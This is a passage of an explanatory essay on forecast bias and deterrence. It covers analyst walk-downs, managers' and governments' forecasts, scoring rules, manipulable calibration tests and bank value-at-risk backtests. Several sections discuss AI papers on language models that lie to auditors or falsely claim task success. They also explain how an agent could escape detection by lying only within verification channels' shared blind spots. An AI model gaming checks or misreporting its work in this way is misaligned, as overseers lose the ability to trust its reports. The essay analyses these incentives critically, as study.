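Richardson and colleagues followed the median forecast for each company. A falling median does not mean that individual analysts start too high and finish too low, because different analysts may account for the two ends. Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, followed each analyst's first and last forecast of a company's annual earnings. They had 182,712 such pairs from 2002 to 2017:

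| First forecast | Last forecast | Individual analysts | Median of all analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too low (walk-down) | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Too high | Too high | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Too low | Too low | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Too low | Too high | 12.3% | 10.8% |

Fewer than one in four pairs was a walk-down, and slightly more than half of the first forecasts were already too low. The average forecast still fell because the overestimates were larger, so they changed more as both groups moved towards actual earnings. First forecasts that were too high exceeded actual earnings by 38% on average, while those that were too low fell short by 15%. Across both groups, the first forecasts were about 10% too high on average, and the last forecasts were about 1% too high.

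Jensen and colleagues also looked at near misses. If analysts who started too high were deliberately arranging a pleasant surprise, many more of them should have finished just below the actual figure than just above it. Jensen and colleagues split these analysts into four groups, and in three of them near misses fell about equally on either side. Only the group that started closest to the actual figure showed a clear gap, of 11 percentage points. Analysts who started too low gradually raised their forecasts, but finished just below the actual figure more often than just above it, by between 9 and 38 points.

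Analysts didn't walk down forecasts consistently from year to year either. Those who walked down a forecast for a company had done the same for that company the year before only 28% of the time. Walk-downs were no more frequent in years when managers issued public guidance (22.9%) than in years when they did not (24.1%), which fits poorly with the theory that managers talk analysts down.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that the typical analyst lowers a forecast on request, but they are weaker evidence that forecasts are free of pressure. Jensen and colleagues compare the 23.6% of forecasts that started too high and ended too low with the 25% expected if all four paths were equally likely, but there is no reason to expect equal likelihood. It is more informative to compare the forecasts that crossed the actual figure in each direction. Of those that started too high, 49% ended too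 low, whereas only 24% of those that started too low ended too high. Nearly two-thirds of all last forecasts were too low, so companies usually beat them anyway, mostly because analysts had been too cautious all year.

The studies also cover different periods, with Richardson and colleagues' data ending in 2001 and Jensen and colleagues' beginning in 2002. In late 2000 American regulators barred companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before releasing it to the public. The ban was therefore in force for all of the later data but only about the last year of the earlier data. Private hints may have mattered more in the 1990s than later, and public guidance is a poor measure of them.

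Another explanation is that earnings are harder to predict early in the year. Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson (2016), in *The Interactive Role of Difficulty and Incentives in Explaining the Annual Earnings Forecast Walkdown*, draw on psychological research on motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want as long as they can find a respectable argument for it. When earnings are hard to predict, a wide range of forecasts is defensible, and an analyst who wants to please the company can choose from the top of the range. As the year goes on, the range narrows and the optimism fades.

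On this view, error and distortion are hard to separate even in principle, because the analyst may believe the flattering forecast. But evidence that narrows the range of forecasts they can defend would restrain forecasters whether or not they believe their own numbers.

### Managers' own forecasts

Managers know more about their company than analysts do, and many publish their own forecasts. Research on the late 1960s and early 1970s found that these forecasts were too high on average, but several later studies found no average bias.

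*A Reexamination of Bias in Management Earnings Forecasts* (Choi, 2000) suggests that some studies found no bias because they pooled forecasts made at different horizons. Managers' long-range forecasts were too high and their short-range ones too low, so the errors can cancel out when averaged. For example, if half of a company's forecasts are long-range and five cents too high, and the other half are short-range and five cents too low, the average error is zero.

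*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) asks when managers would expect to get away with biasing their forecasts, because the horizon alone doesn't show whether they do it on purpose. The eventual earnings report shows whether a forecast was wrong, but not why. A large miss looks suspicious at a company with steady earnings but could easily be bad luck at one with volatile earnings, so managers at volatile companies can bias their forecasts with less risk. The risks include a lower share price, which traders call a "liar's discount", and lawsuits if someone can prove the manager knew the forecast was false.

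Rogers and Stocken collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings that 600 American companies issued between 1996 and 2000. They used only the first forecast for each year, issued on average 191 days before the year ended, because managers should gain most from misleading people early. To measure how hard each company's earnings were to predict, they combined five indicators: how much analysts disagreed, how much analysts' past errors had varied, the gap between the shares' buying and selling prices, cash flow growth, and the width of the manager's forecast range.

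They then picked two motives that would bias forecasts in opposite directions. Managers of a company in financial distress want to appear to be turning it around, so they would be expected to forecast too high. Managers in an industry dominated by a few companies have large profits to protect, so they may forecast too low to avoid attracting new competitors.

Both biases were stronger where earnings were harder to predict. This effect was about nine standard errors from zero for distressed companies, which tended to forecast high, and just over three for companies in concentrated industries, which tended to forecast low. Forecasts made longer before the year-end were also more optimistic, whatever the motive. Stocken summed up the main result for Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, by saying that managers manipulate forecasts less when they are more likely to be found out.

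The most persuasive evidence is that the errors have opposite signs. Unpredictable earnings should make honest forecasts less accurate, but that alone doesn't explain why forecasts err upward in one kind of company and downward in another, each time in the direction that suits the manager. Motivated reasoning could still explain both, since managers of a hard-to-predict company have more room for sincere hope as well as for safe dishonesty. The measure of difficulty can't distinguish sincere hope from dishonesty. Rogers and Stocken also didn't test whether a nearer check reduces the effect of a motive, because they entered the horizon only as a separate influence, so their result concerns how clearly a check exposes shading rather than how soon it comes.

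When a manager's forecast was higher than analysts expected, investors discounted it at once, and by more if the company's circumstances predicted an inflated figure. They took forecasts lower than analysts expected at face value, yet these were no less inflated, with an average error of 1.8% of the share price compared with 1.5% for the higher forecasts. Over the following 30 trading days, share prices drifted in the direction that corrected for the predictable part of the error.

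Managers who lowered expectations six months before the year-end still left them too high on average, so the part of the walk-down that takes forecasts below the actual figure must happen later. This fits Choi's finding of pessimism at short horizons.

Reported earnings are an imperfect check on a manager's forecast because the manager also has some control over them. Accounting rules leave room for judgment about when to record costs and sales, and Rogers and Stocken cite evidence that managers who have published a forecast use this room to bring reported earnings into line with it. A forecast may therefore look accurate partly because the manager adjusted the accounts. Auditors limit such adjustments but do not eliminate them.

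### Governments and their budgets

A finance minister who forecasts strong growth can promise more spending or lower taxes without showing a larger deficit. The official figures that settle the matter may arrive after the next election. In a 2011 article, *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average they were too optimistic by these amounts:

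| Years ahead | Economic growth | Budget balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| 2 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| 3 | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

Some of this is probably honest error. A recession that nobody foresaw makes every earlier forecast look too optimistic, and one is more likely to occur within the span of a three-year forecast. But Frankel also found that the bias was worse in booms, and worse still in countries subject to the euro area's budget rules, which cap the deficit at 3% of GDP.

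In their 2013 article *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficit was already above the limit of 3% of GDP. They forecast a rapid improvement that did not come. A government over the limit has to show how it will get back under, and a rosy forecast is less painful than a tax rise. So although the rule was meant as a check, governments benefited from an optimistic forecast immediately, while the penalty for missing it was distant and uncertain. When Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits, the European Union set their fines at zero in 2016.

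An honest forecaster would also expect a very large deficit to shrink, since more ordinary years tend to follow unusual ones. That would justify forecasting some improvement, but not repeatedly overestimating it.

Frankel favours taking the forecast away from the people who benefit from it. In Chile, panels of experts from outside the government estimate the economy's trend output and the long-run price of copper, a major source of public revenue. The government must use their estimates to work out how much it can spend. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even in booms. Within the euro area, Frankel and Schreger found less bias in countries where an independent institution supplied budget forecasts.

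Later evidence on such institutions, usually called fiscal councils, is similar. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues, 2019) reported that countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Countries that set up a council may already have cared more about honest budgets, so the comparison probably overstates what a council would achieve elsewhere. This self-selection is less of a problem in the euro area, where governments have had to base their budgets since 2013 on economic forecasts that an independent body produces or endorses. Endorsement is the weaker arrangement because the ministry still chooses the forecast and the council only has to find it plausible. The ministry can then stay at the optimistic end of the plausible range, much as Bradshaw and colleagues suggest analysts do.

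Making forecasters independent does not prevent honest errors. Britain handed its official forecasts to the independent Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. The office had no spending plans to protect, yet for years it expected productivity growth to return to its old rate, and its forecasts were too high. It cut the forecast sharply in 2017, after repeated comparisons with the outcome had made the error hard to explain away.

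## When a later check makes honest reporting pay: formal results

A euro-area government that deliberately distorted its budget forecast gained immediately and risked only a distant, uncertain fine, so the distortion was worthwhile. Simple models show how soon a penalty must come, and how large it must be, to make honesty the better choice. They also show how hard it can be to tell a deliberately distorted forecast from an honest one.

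### Gain now, penalty later

Suppose that someone gains G today by misreporting a figure. T years later a checker examines the figure, detects the misreport with probability d, and imposes a penalty F. People care less about distant losses, so each year of delay multiplies the weight of the penalty by a discount factor δ, a number below 1. Misreporting pays if

G > δ^T × d × F

If lying brings a gain of 10, the penalty is 40, the detection probability is 0.5 and the yearly discount factor is 0.9, then a check after one year carries a discounted expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18. This exceeds the gain, so honesty is the better choice. If the check comes after ten years, the expected penalty is only about 7, and lying is the better choice. The gain and the expected penalty are equal at a delay of about six and a half years.

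If the penalty falls on the person who stated the figure, the discount factor reflects job turnover as well as impatience, because that person must still be in the job when the check comes. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year and has a 20% chance each year of moving on has a factor of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Even with a check after three years, the discounted penalty is then less than 9, which is too small to deter misreporting.

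An earlier check isn't always better, because evidence takes time to build up. Suppose that each year of use has a 20% chance of exposing the lie if nothing has exposed it before, and that the checker sees all the evidence to date:

| Check after | Chance of detection | Expected penalty, discounted to today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 7.2 |
| 2 years | 36% | 11.7 |
| 5 years | 67% | 15.9 |
| 10 years | 89% | 12.4 |
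| 15 years | 96% | 7.9 |

With a gain of 10, checks after one year and after 15 years fail to deter lying, and a check after five years deters it most strongly. This assumes that the liar collects the whole gain on the first day. If a false figure instead brings in 10 every year until the check, delaying the check to two years raises the gain to 19 but the expected penalty only to 11.7. No date in the table then deters lying, so deterrence requires a larger penalty.

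The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh gains against expected punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a pair of language models, one that answers questions and one that audits the answers. The auditor receives a reward for each false answer it catches, but it also receives a penalty for every audit and an extra penalty if the audited answer was honest. If nearly all answers are honest, auditing stops being worthwhile, and once audits stop, lying becomes worthwhile again.

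In their model, the two sides balance when the share of answers the auditor checks equals the gain from lying divided by the penalty. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, that share is 25%. Doubling the penalty lowers it to 12.5%. The share of honest answers at the balance point depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. If a catch earns 5, an audit costs 1 and auditing an honest answer costs 1 more, two-thirds of answers are honest. A harsher penalty therefore makes audits rarer at that point without making answers more honest. Agarwal and colleagues add that behaviour may never settle there, and they propose adjusting the rewards continually. A simpler remedy is for a regulator to commit to a fixed rate of inspections and keep to it even when recent inspections have found nothing.

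### Telling a lie from bad luck

In the deterrence condition, the checker never punishes an honest person. With forecasts, punishing honest people is hard to avoid, since honest forecasts often turn out wrong. Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, modelled a manager who tells an investor something the investor cannot verify. If they deal with each other only once, the investor has no reason to believe the manager, so no information passes. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the manager almost always tells the truth, provided that the manager is patient enough, the later accounting report is informative enough, and the investor judges the manager's record over a long enough period.

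Patience corresponds to the discount factor, and the accounting report corresponds to the chance of detection. The long record is needed because honest managers can have bad luck. Suppose that a manager's honest announcements of good news come true 70% of the time and invented ones 50% of the time. An investor who stops listening if the first announcement doesn't come true punishes 30% of honest managers and 50% of liars. One who waits for 20 announcements, and stops listening if fewer than 12 came true, punishes 11% of honest managers and 75% of liars. Waiting for 100 announcements, with a threshold of 60, punishes about 1% of honest managers and 97% of liars. But the longer the investor waits, the less a liar cares about the penalty.

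A more recent theorem shows how much depends on allowing for bad luck. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers a software assistant that chooses between high and low effort, earns a bonus for each verified success, and loses all future bonuses after one verified failure. Suppose the bonus is 10, high effort costs 5 and succeeds 80% of the time, and low effort costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time. After the cost of effort, the assistant earns an average of 3 per period from high effort and 4 from low effort. By Su's formula, it chooses high effort if its discount factor per period is at least (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25.

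The proof, however, treats high effort as if it never failed and low effort as if it always did. In the example, even a hard-working assistant has a 20% chance of losing everything in each period, which makes the relationship less valuable to it. Slacking raises that chance by only 30 percentage points. If V is the value of continuing to work hard, then V = 3 + 0.8δV, and hard work is worthwhile only if 0.3δV is at least 1. That requires a discount factor of at least 0.59, more than twice Su's figure. A harsh response to a single failure therefore deters slacking less than the proof suggests when honest effort can also fail.

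### Scoring rules as penalties

When the reported figure is a probability, a checker can replace the all-or-nothing penalty with a payment that depends on a score. The Brier score is suitable because it is *proper*, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected score by stating their true belief. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

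Nobody can remove the first term, and the second is the cost of misstating.

The penalty for misreporting is tiny for rare events. If a product has a 5% chance of failing and the company states 1%, the expected score rises by 0.04², or 0.0016, from 0.0475 to 0.0491. Stating 54% when the truth is 50% raises the expected score by the same amount, although understating a risk fivefold is usually far more serious.

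The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. It is also proper, and it is much more sensitive near zero. Stating 1% instead of 5% adds

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

to the expected score. The two scores have different units, so comparing 0.041 with 0.0016 directly means little. As a share of what an honest forecaster would expect to score, the increase is 21% for the logarithmic score and 3% for the Brier score. The logarithmic score also treats the fivefold understatement as about 13 times as costly as stating 54% for 50%.

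A checker could try to solve the problem by raising the penalty per point of the score. To make the false 1% cost 10 on average, each point would have to cost 6,250 under the Brier score and about 242 under the logarithmic score. In the 95% of cases in which the product works, stating 1% would then save the company about 15 under the Brier score and 10 under the logarithmic score, compared with reporting honestly. In the other 5%, it would lose an extra 485 or 390. With either score, deterrence comes from a large penalty that rarely falls due, which is hard to enforce because a company that cannot pay, or expects a rescue, will disregard most of it.

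A further weakness of proper scores is that they make honesty optimal only for a forecaster with no other stake in the figure. Small misstatements cost almost nothing, because the cost grows with the square of the gap between the stated risk and the true one. Suppose that each percentage point taken off the stated risk brings in 0.8 from customers, and that the company pays 1,000 per point of the Brier score. The most profitable misstatement is then four percentage points, which brings in 3.2 and costs 1.6. Doubling the payment to 2,000 halves the misstatement to two points but does not eliminate it.

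### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A checker might accept or reject forecasters based on their calibration, rather than pay them by score. A forecaster who knows nothing can often pass such a test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate this with a test that compares the average forecast chance of rain with how often it rains. The forecaster gives rain a 50% chance on the first day. After that, the forecaster says 100% if the forecasts so far have been too low on average, and 0% if they have been too high.

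If it rains on the first day, the forecasts are half a rainy day too low, so the forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain for the second. If it rains again, they are still half a day too low, and if it is dry, they are half a day too high. The running error never exceeds half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain. The rule is the same as predicting, with complete certainty, that today's weather will repeat tomorrow.

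A standard calibration test would catch this forecaster, because it checks each stated probability separately and might show that it rained on only 60% of the "100%" days. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can pass the standard test too, by choosing some forecasts at random. Any fixed rule can fail, because it might happen to rain on every day the rule gives a figure below 50% and on no other day, which puts every forecast on the wrong side. Someone who picks at random between 49% and 51% avoids this, because the weather cannot depend on a draw that hasn't happened yet.

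Olszewski and Sandroni generalised the result to every test that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far. If such a test passes true forecasts 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever happens and however long the record. The result can be explained as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities of rain. A forecaster who knew those probabilities could state them and pass 95% of the time. A standard theorem on two-player games then implies that some random strategy does almost as well without knowing them.

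A forecaster can pass a test without being useful. If rain falls at random on half of all days, the forecaster who repeats yesterday's weather has a Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as that of someone who always says 50%. A checker may not know what score a knowledgeable forecaster could achieve, so it helps to compare two forecasters. Suppose one gives 80% to the likelier outcome each day, the other always says 50%, and the likelier outcome occurs on 16 of 20 days. The first forecaster's probabilities then make the actual sequence about 47 times as likely as the second's do. The comparison shows only which of the two is better, and it fails if the ignorant forecaster can copy the other.

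Restricting what the forecaster may claim also restores some of a test's power to catch false claims. A company that states a constant failure rate of 1% has made a forecast for every future trial, and it cannot offset a run of failures by stating a higher rate the next day. An ordinary statistical test can then reject a false claim, given enough trials. However, a checker who knows that the rate is constant hardly needs the company, because, as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, the checker can learn the rate from the data alone. Such a claim is most useful before much data has come in.

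The trick also fails if forecasters must announce in advance what they would predict after every possible sequence of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of such plans that rarely rejects the truth and that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. No organisation could write down a complete plan, but it could publish part of one, such as "if more than three units fail by March, we will raise our estimate for the year to 4%". The theorem covers only complete plans, so it is unclear how much protection a partial one gives.

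How experts are paid also matters. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that contracts which reward experts when data confirm their theories cannot separate the informed from the ignorant, whereas some contracts that penalise experts when data refute their theories can. This favours penalties over bonuses, but the result is about detecting ignorance. Catching a company that knows its failure rate and states a lower one is a different problem, because the company is contradicting the facts rather than guessing at them.

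### Checking revisions before the outcome is known

A checker can learn from how a forecast changes, even years before the outcome is known. If a forecaster says 60% today but expects to say 50% next month, they already believe 50% and should say so now. Honest revisions therefore average zero, given everything the forecaster knows. The walk-down in analysts' forecasts breaks this rule, since anyone who knew about it could predict the average revision.

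Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a second rule, about the size of revisions. They measure *movement* by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects. For anyone who revises correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a forecast starts at 50% and ends in certainty, uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0, so expected movement is 0.25, whether the news comes all at once or in a hundred pieces.

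Suppose that a test result will justify raising a 50% forecast to 75% or lowering it to 25%, after which the outcome becomes known. The first revision adds 0.0625 to movement. With a probability of 75% the outcome then agrees with the test, which adds another 0.0625. Otherwise the forecast has to travel 75 points the other way, which adds 0.5625. The average total is

0.0625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.25

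A forecaster who misreads the test result gets a different total:

| Forecast after the test result | Average movement | Compared with 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% (reacts too little) | 0.22 | 12% too low |
| 75% or 25% (correct) | 0.25 | equal |
| 90% or 10% (reacts too much) | 0.37 | 48% too high |

For a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). This difference averages zero if the forecaster expects no change, which is why the equality holds. The average is positive when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, as they do after an overreaction. The difference is always zero for a revision that starts at exactly 50%, so the test cannot detect a mistake in that revision until later ones correct it.

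The two rules detect different faults. In simulations from a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin gave forecasters a long series of signals and recorded how often each test detected a fault when applied to 100 series of forecasts. Such a test gives a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Fault | Test of average drift | Test of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts too little to news | 8% | 63% |
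| Reacts too much to news | 3% | 62% |
| Gives too much weight to earlier opinion | 10% | 100% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 52% | 6% |

A company that publishes a flattering first figure and then revises it in line with the evidence resembles the forecaster in the last row. The plain test of drift detects this kind of distortion much better than the other test, but with 100 series it still misses it nearly half the time.

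A single series of forecasts is weak evidence of bias unless it moves a lot. If a machine has a 50% chance of breaking down during the year, an honest forecast of a breakdown falls slightly each week the machine keeps running, and in half of all cases it reaches zero, which looks just like a walk-down. In the other half, the forecast jumps to 100%, so a checker has to see many machines before the average revision is informative. Excessive movement is easier to detect. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, correct revisions have less than a 5% chance of producing total movement above 2.7 from a 50% start.

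People who aren't trying to deceive anyone also fail the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and whose pay didn't depend on accuracy. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting alone could explain this only if the random error in a forecast near 50% had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which seems too large. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the excess was only about 5% after very rapid changes were removed.

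One likely reason for the excess movement is that people react too much to weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this tendency in an experiment and in market data. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that ordinary people's wage expectations in a national survey moved more than five times as much as they should have. Excess movement is therefore a sign of poor forecasting and only weak evidence of dishonesty.

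A company can pass both tests until the outcome arrives by repeating "1%" every month, whatever it learns, because its forecasts then show no drift and no movement. Checkers who treat drift in either direction as suspicious may encourage this, because a company that corrects a false starting figure draws attention to it. The tests work best on forecasters who have some other reason to keep their figures up to date, such as traders or analysts whose clients compare them with rivals.

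### Effort moves to what the checker measures

In the results so far, the reported figure could be true or false, but the conduct behind it was fixed. A check can also change that conduct. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

A small example shows how. An engineer divides effort between faults that appear within a month, which a checker counts, and faults that take years to appear, which nobody counts. The engineer cares equally about both, and effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. If a is effort on early faults, b is effort on late faults and w is the bonus per unit of a, suppose that the engineer maximises

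(6 + w)a + 6b − (a² + b²)/2 − ab/2

The best choices are:

| Bonus for early faults | Effort on early faults | Effort on late faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

Total effort rises, and the published count of early faults reflects a real improvement. But if late faults cause most of the harm, the product has become more dangerous, and a customer who judges its long-run safety by the early count will be wrong.

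The result depends on the formula's last term. If work on early faults made work on late ones easier, for instance because both need the same testing equipment, ab/2 would have a positive sign. A bonus of 3 would then raise effort on early faults from 12 to 16 and on late faults from 12 to 14. So before attaching a large reward or penalty to a short-horizon check, an organisation needs to know whether the work that improves the early figure also improves the later outcome. If it does not, a weaker incentive or a fixed salary with no bonus may do less damage.

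### Adding independent checks

An obvious response is to check more things in more ways. Su offers a theorem about how quickly this works. Suppose that K verification channels, such as a log of the system's actions, an automatic test and a human reviewer, each detect a false claim with probability s₁, s₂ and so on, independently of one another. Su's theorem is that

gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K)

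With three channels that each catch half of all false claims, the bound is 12.5%. With ten it is 0.1%.

The product gives the chance that a false claim escapes every channel. But Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false, which also depends on how many false claims people make. Suppose an agent makes 20 true claims and 80 false ones, and three channels catch 70 of the false ones. Of the 30 claims left, ten are false, or 33%, well above the bound of 12.5%. The bound holds only if the denominator also includes the 70 claims already exposed.

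The theorem's condition on penalties is also too weak to stop anyone from lying. Su assumes that the penalty for a detected false claim at least offsets the gain. If it offsets the gain exactly, a liar breaks even when caught and gains when missed, so lying is always worthwhile. With a larger penalty, the deterrence condition applies, and extra channels deter a lie only once the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose the gain is 10, the immediate penalty is 40 and each channel detects 10% of lies. The expected penalty is 4 with one channel, 7.6 with two and 10.8 with three, so it takes three channels to deter the lie. Across many people with different gains, lying would decline more gradually as channels were added, but the rate would depend on those gains as well as on the number of channels.

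Su's evidence does not test the theorem. In a simulation of 3,000-task workloads, basing the review on a single measure instead of several raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%. A large effect was unlikely, because a false claim's chance of surviving in the simulator depends on the audit and on how verifiable the task is, not on the number of measures in the review. Su also ran 240 trials with real language models, in which false claims of success made up less than 2% of the total in every condition. That result is encouraging for those models on short tasks with an outside check, but it left almost no gaming for extra measures to reduce.

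Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose each channel still catches half of all false claims, but 20% of them cannot be detected by any channel. Each channel therefore catches 62.5% of the rest. The table gives the share of false claims that every channel misses.

| Number of channels | Independent | With a shared 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
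| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

A checker who tests each channel separately will find the same 50% in both cases. To find the blind spot, they would have to compare which claims the different channels miss, and they would need some other way of knowing which claims were false.

Even the last column is too favourable if the liar knows where the blind spot is. Someone who lies only about things that no channel can detect faces an expected penalty of zero, however large F is. Su accepts that the theorem fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it, recommends assigning audits at random, and asks organisations to report where independence fails. Random audits prevent a liar from guessing which claims a channel will check, but they don't help with claims that no channel can assess. If three separate firms each inspect a product in its first month, they will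 all miss a fault that takes five years to appear, and adding a fourth firm that month would not help. A single inspection in the sixth year could find the fault.

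## Banks' own risk estimates and the regulators who test them

Large banks have calculated their own trading risk for regulators since the late 1990s. A bank that reports less risk can operate with less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, so it gains by understating its risk. Its regulator can start comparing the reported risk with actual losses the next day. This arrangement has lasted long enough to show how banks behave when a check comes soon and carries a penalty.

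### Value-at-risk

A bank's *value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $10 million is forecasting a 1% chance of losing more than that tomorrow. Regulators call a day when the loss exceeds the VaR an *exception*. A well-calibrated bank has two or three exceptions a year.

Under rules agreed in 1996, banks must hold capital of at least three times their average ten-day VaR over the last 60 trading days. Banks typically calculate the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by √10, or about 3.16. A steady one-day VaR of $10 million therefore becomes $32 million over ten days and requires about $95 million of capital.

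Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, calculated that this requirement averaged $1.67 billion per large bank in 2008, equal to about 4% of the banks' core capital and half of their dividend payments.

### The 1996 backtest

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced a test in 1996 to discourage banks from reporting too little risk. The test, described in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), counts exceptions over the latest 250 trading days. Four or fewer put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. More exceptions mean a higher capital multiplier.

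If exceptions are independent and occur on a share q of days, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The last three columns of the table give these chances for an honest bank and for two banks that understate their risk.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
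|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

About 11% of honest banks leave the green zone through bad luck, while 44% of banks with a 2% exception rate, twice the proper rate, stay in it. Starting the yellow zone at four exceptions would reduce the 44% to 26% but raise the 11% to 24%. A longer record would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 days, a limit of 14 exceptions would wrongly flag about 8% of honest banks and miss about 10% of those with a 2% rate, but the regulator would have to wait four years.

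The Committee dealt with this by presuming that a model in the yellow zone is faulty. The multiplier rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for instance by tracing the exceptions to an unforeseeable jump in market volatility. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic.

### Ten days of risk, tested one day at a time

The backtest counts one-day losses, although the capital requirement covers losses over ten days. The Committee decided against comparing ten-day figures with ten-day results because traders change their positions too much in that time. Such a test would also produce few exceptions to count, since a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods and an honest bank would average one exception every four years.

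The one-day test cannot show whether multiplying by √10 is right. It is right if each day's result is independent of the day before and equally variable. If bad days instead tend to follow bad days, with a correlation of 0.2 between one day and the next, ten-day results vary about 20% more than the rule implies. A bank with a perfect one-day VaR would then have the right number of exceptions on average but still understate its ten-day risk. The multiplier of three leaves a margin for such errors, but the backtest does not test whether that margin is wide enough.

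### What understating costs the bank

The Committee chose the higher multipliers to raise a faulty model's capital roughly back to the 99% standard, so the bank makes up the shortfall but faces little added penalty. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank with exceptions on 2% of days has reported a VaR about 12% too low. The next table combines that relationship with the chances above and assumes that the regulator always applies the listed multiplier.

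| True exception rate | Reported VaR, as a share of the correct VaR | Average multiplier | Average capital, compared with an honest bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 2% | 88% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 3% | 81% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 5% | 71% | 3.94 | 91% |

Each understating bank keeps the full capital saving until the exceptions accumulate, and even after the multiplier has risen, it holds less capital than the honest one. By the deterrence condition in the previous section, the multiplier alone isn't enough to deter understatement. Any deterrence must come from the other consequences of leaving the green zone, such as extra scrutiny, the work of answering the regulator's questions and, in the worst case, losing permission to use the model.

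### Too much caution in calm markets

Early evidence nevertheless showed banks overstating their risk. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used confidential daily records from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The records showed 16 exceptions in 3,640 bank-days, compared with an expected 36.

Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The exception rate was 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% in the rest of the sample. At three of the five banks that had exceptions, losses on those days exceeded VaR by an average of more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results.

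Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that Canada's six largest banks were even more cautious. The banks had two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when 74 would have been normal. The researchers estimated that they overstated VaR by 19% to 79%.

Some of this caution arose because banks often calculated VaR separately for each type of trading and added the results. If two desks each have a VaR of $10 million and their results are normally distributed and unrelated, the correct total is about $14 million, because the desks rarely have very bad days at the same time, but adding gives $20 million. American rules required banks that calculated separate figures to add them in this way.

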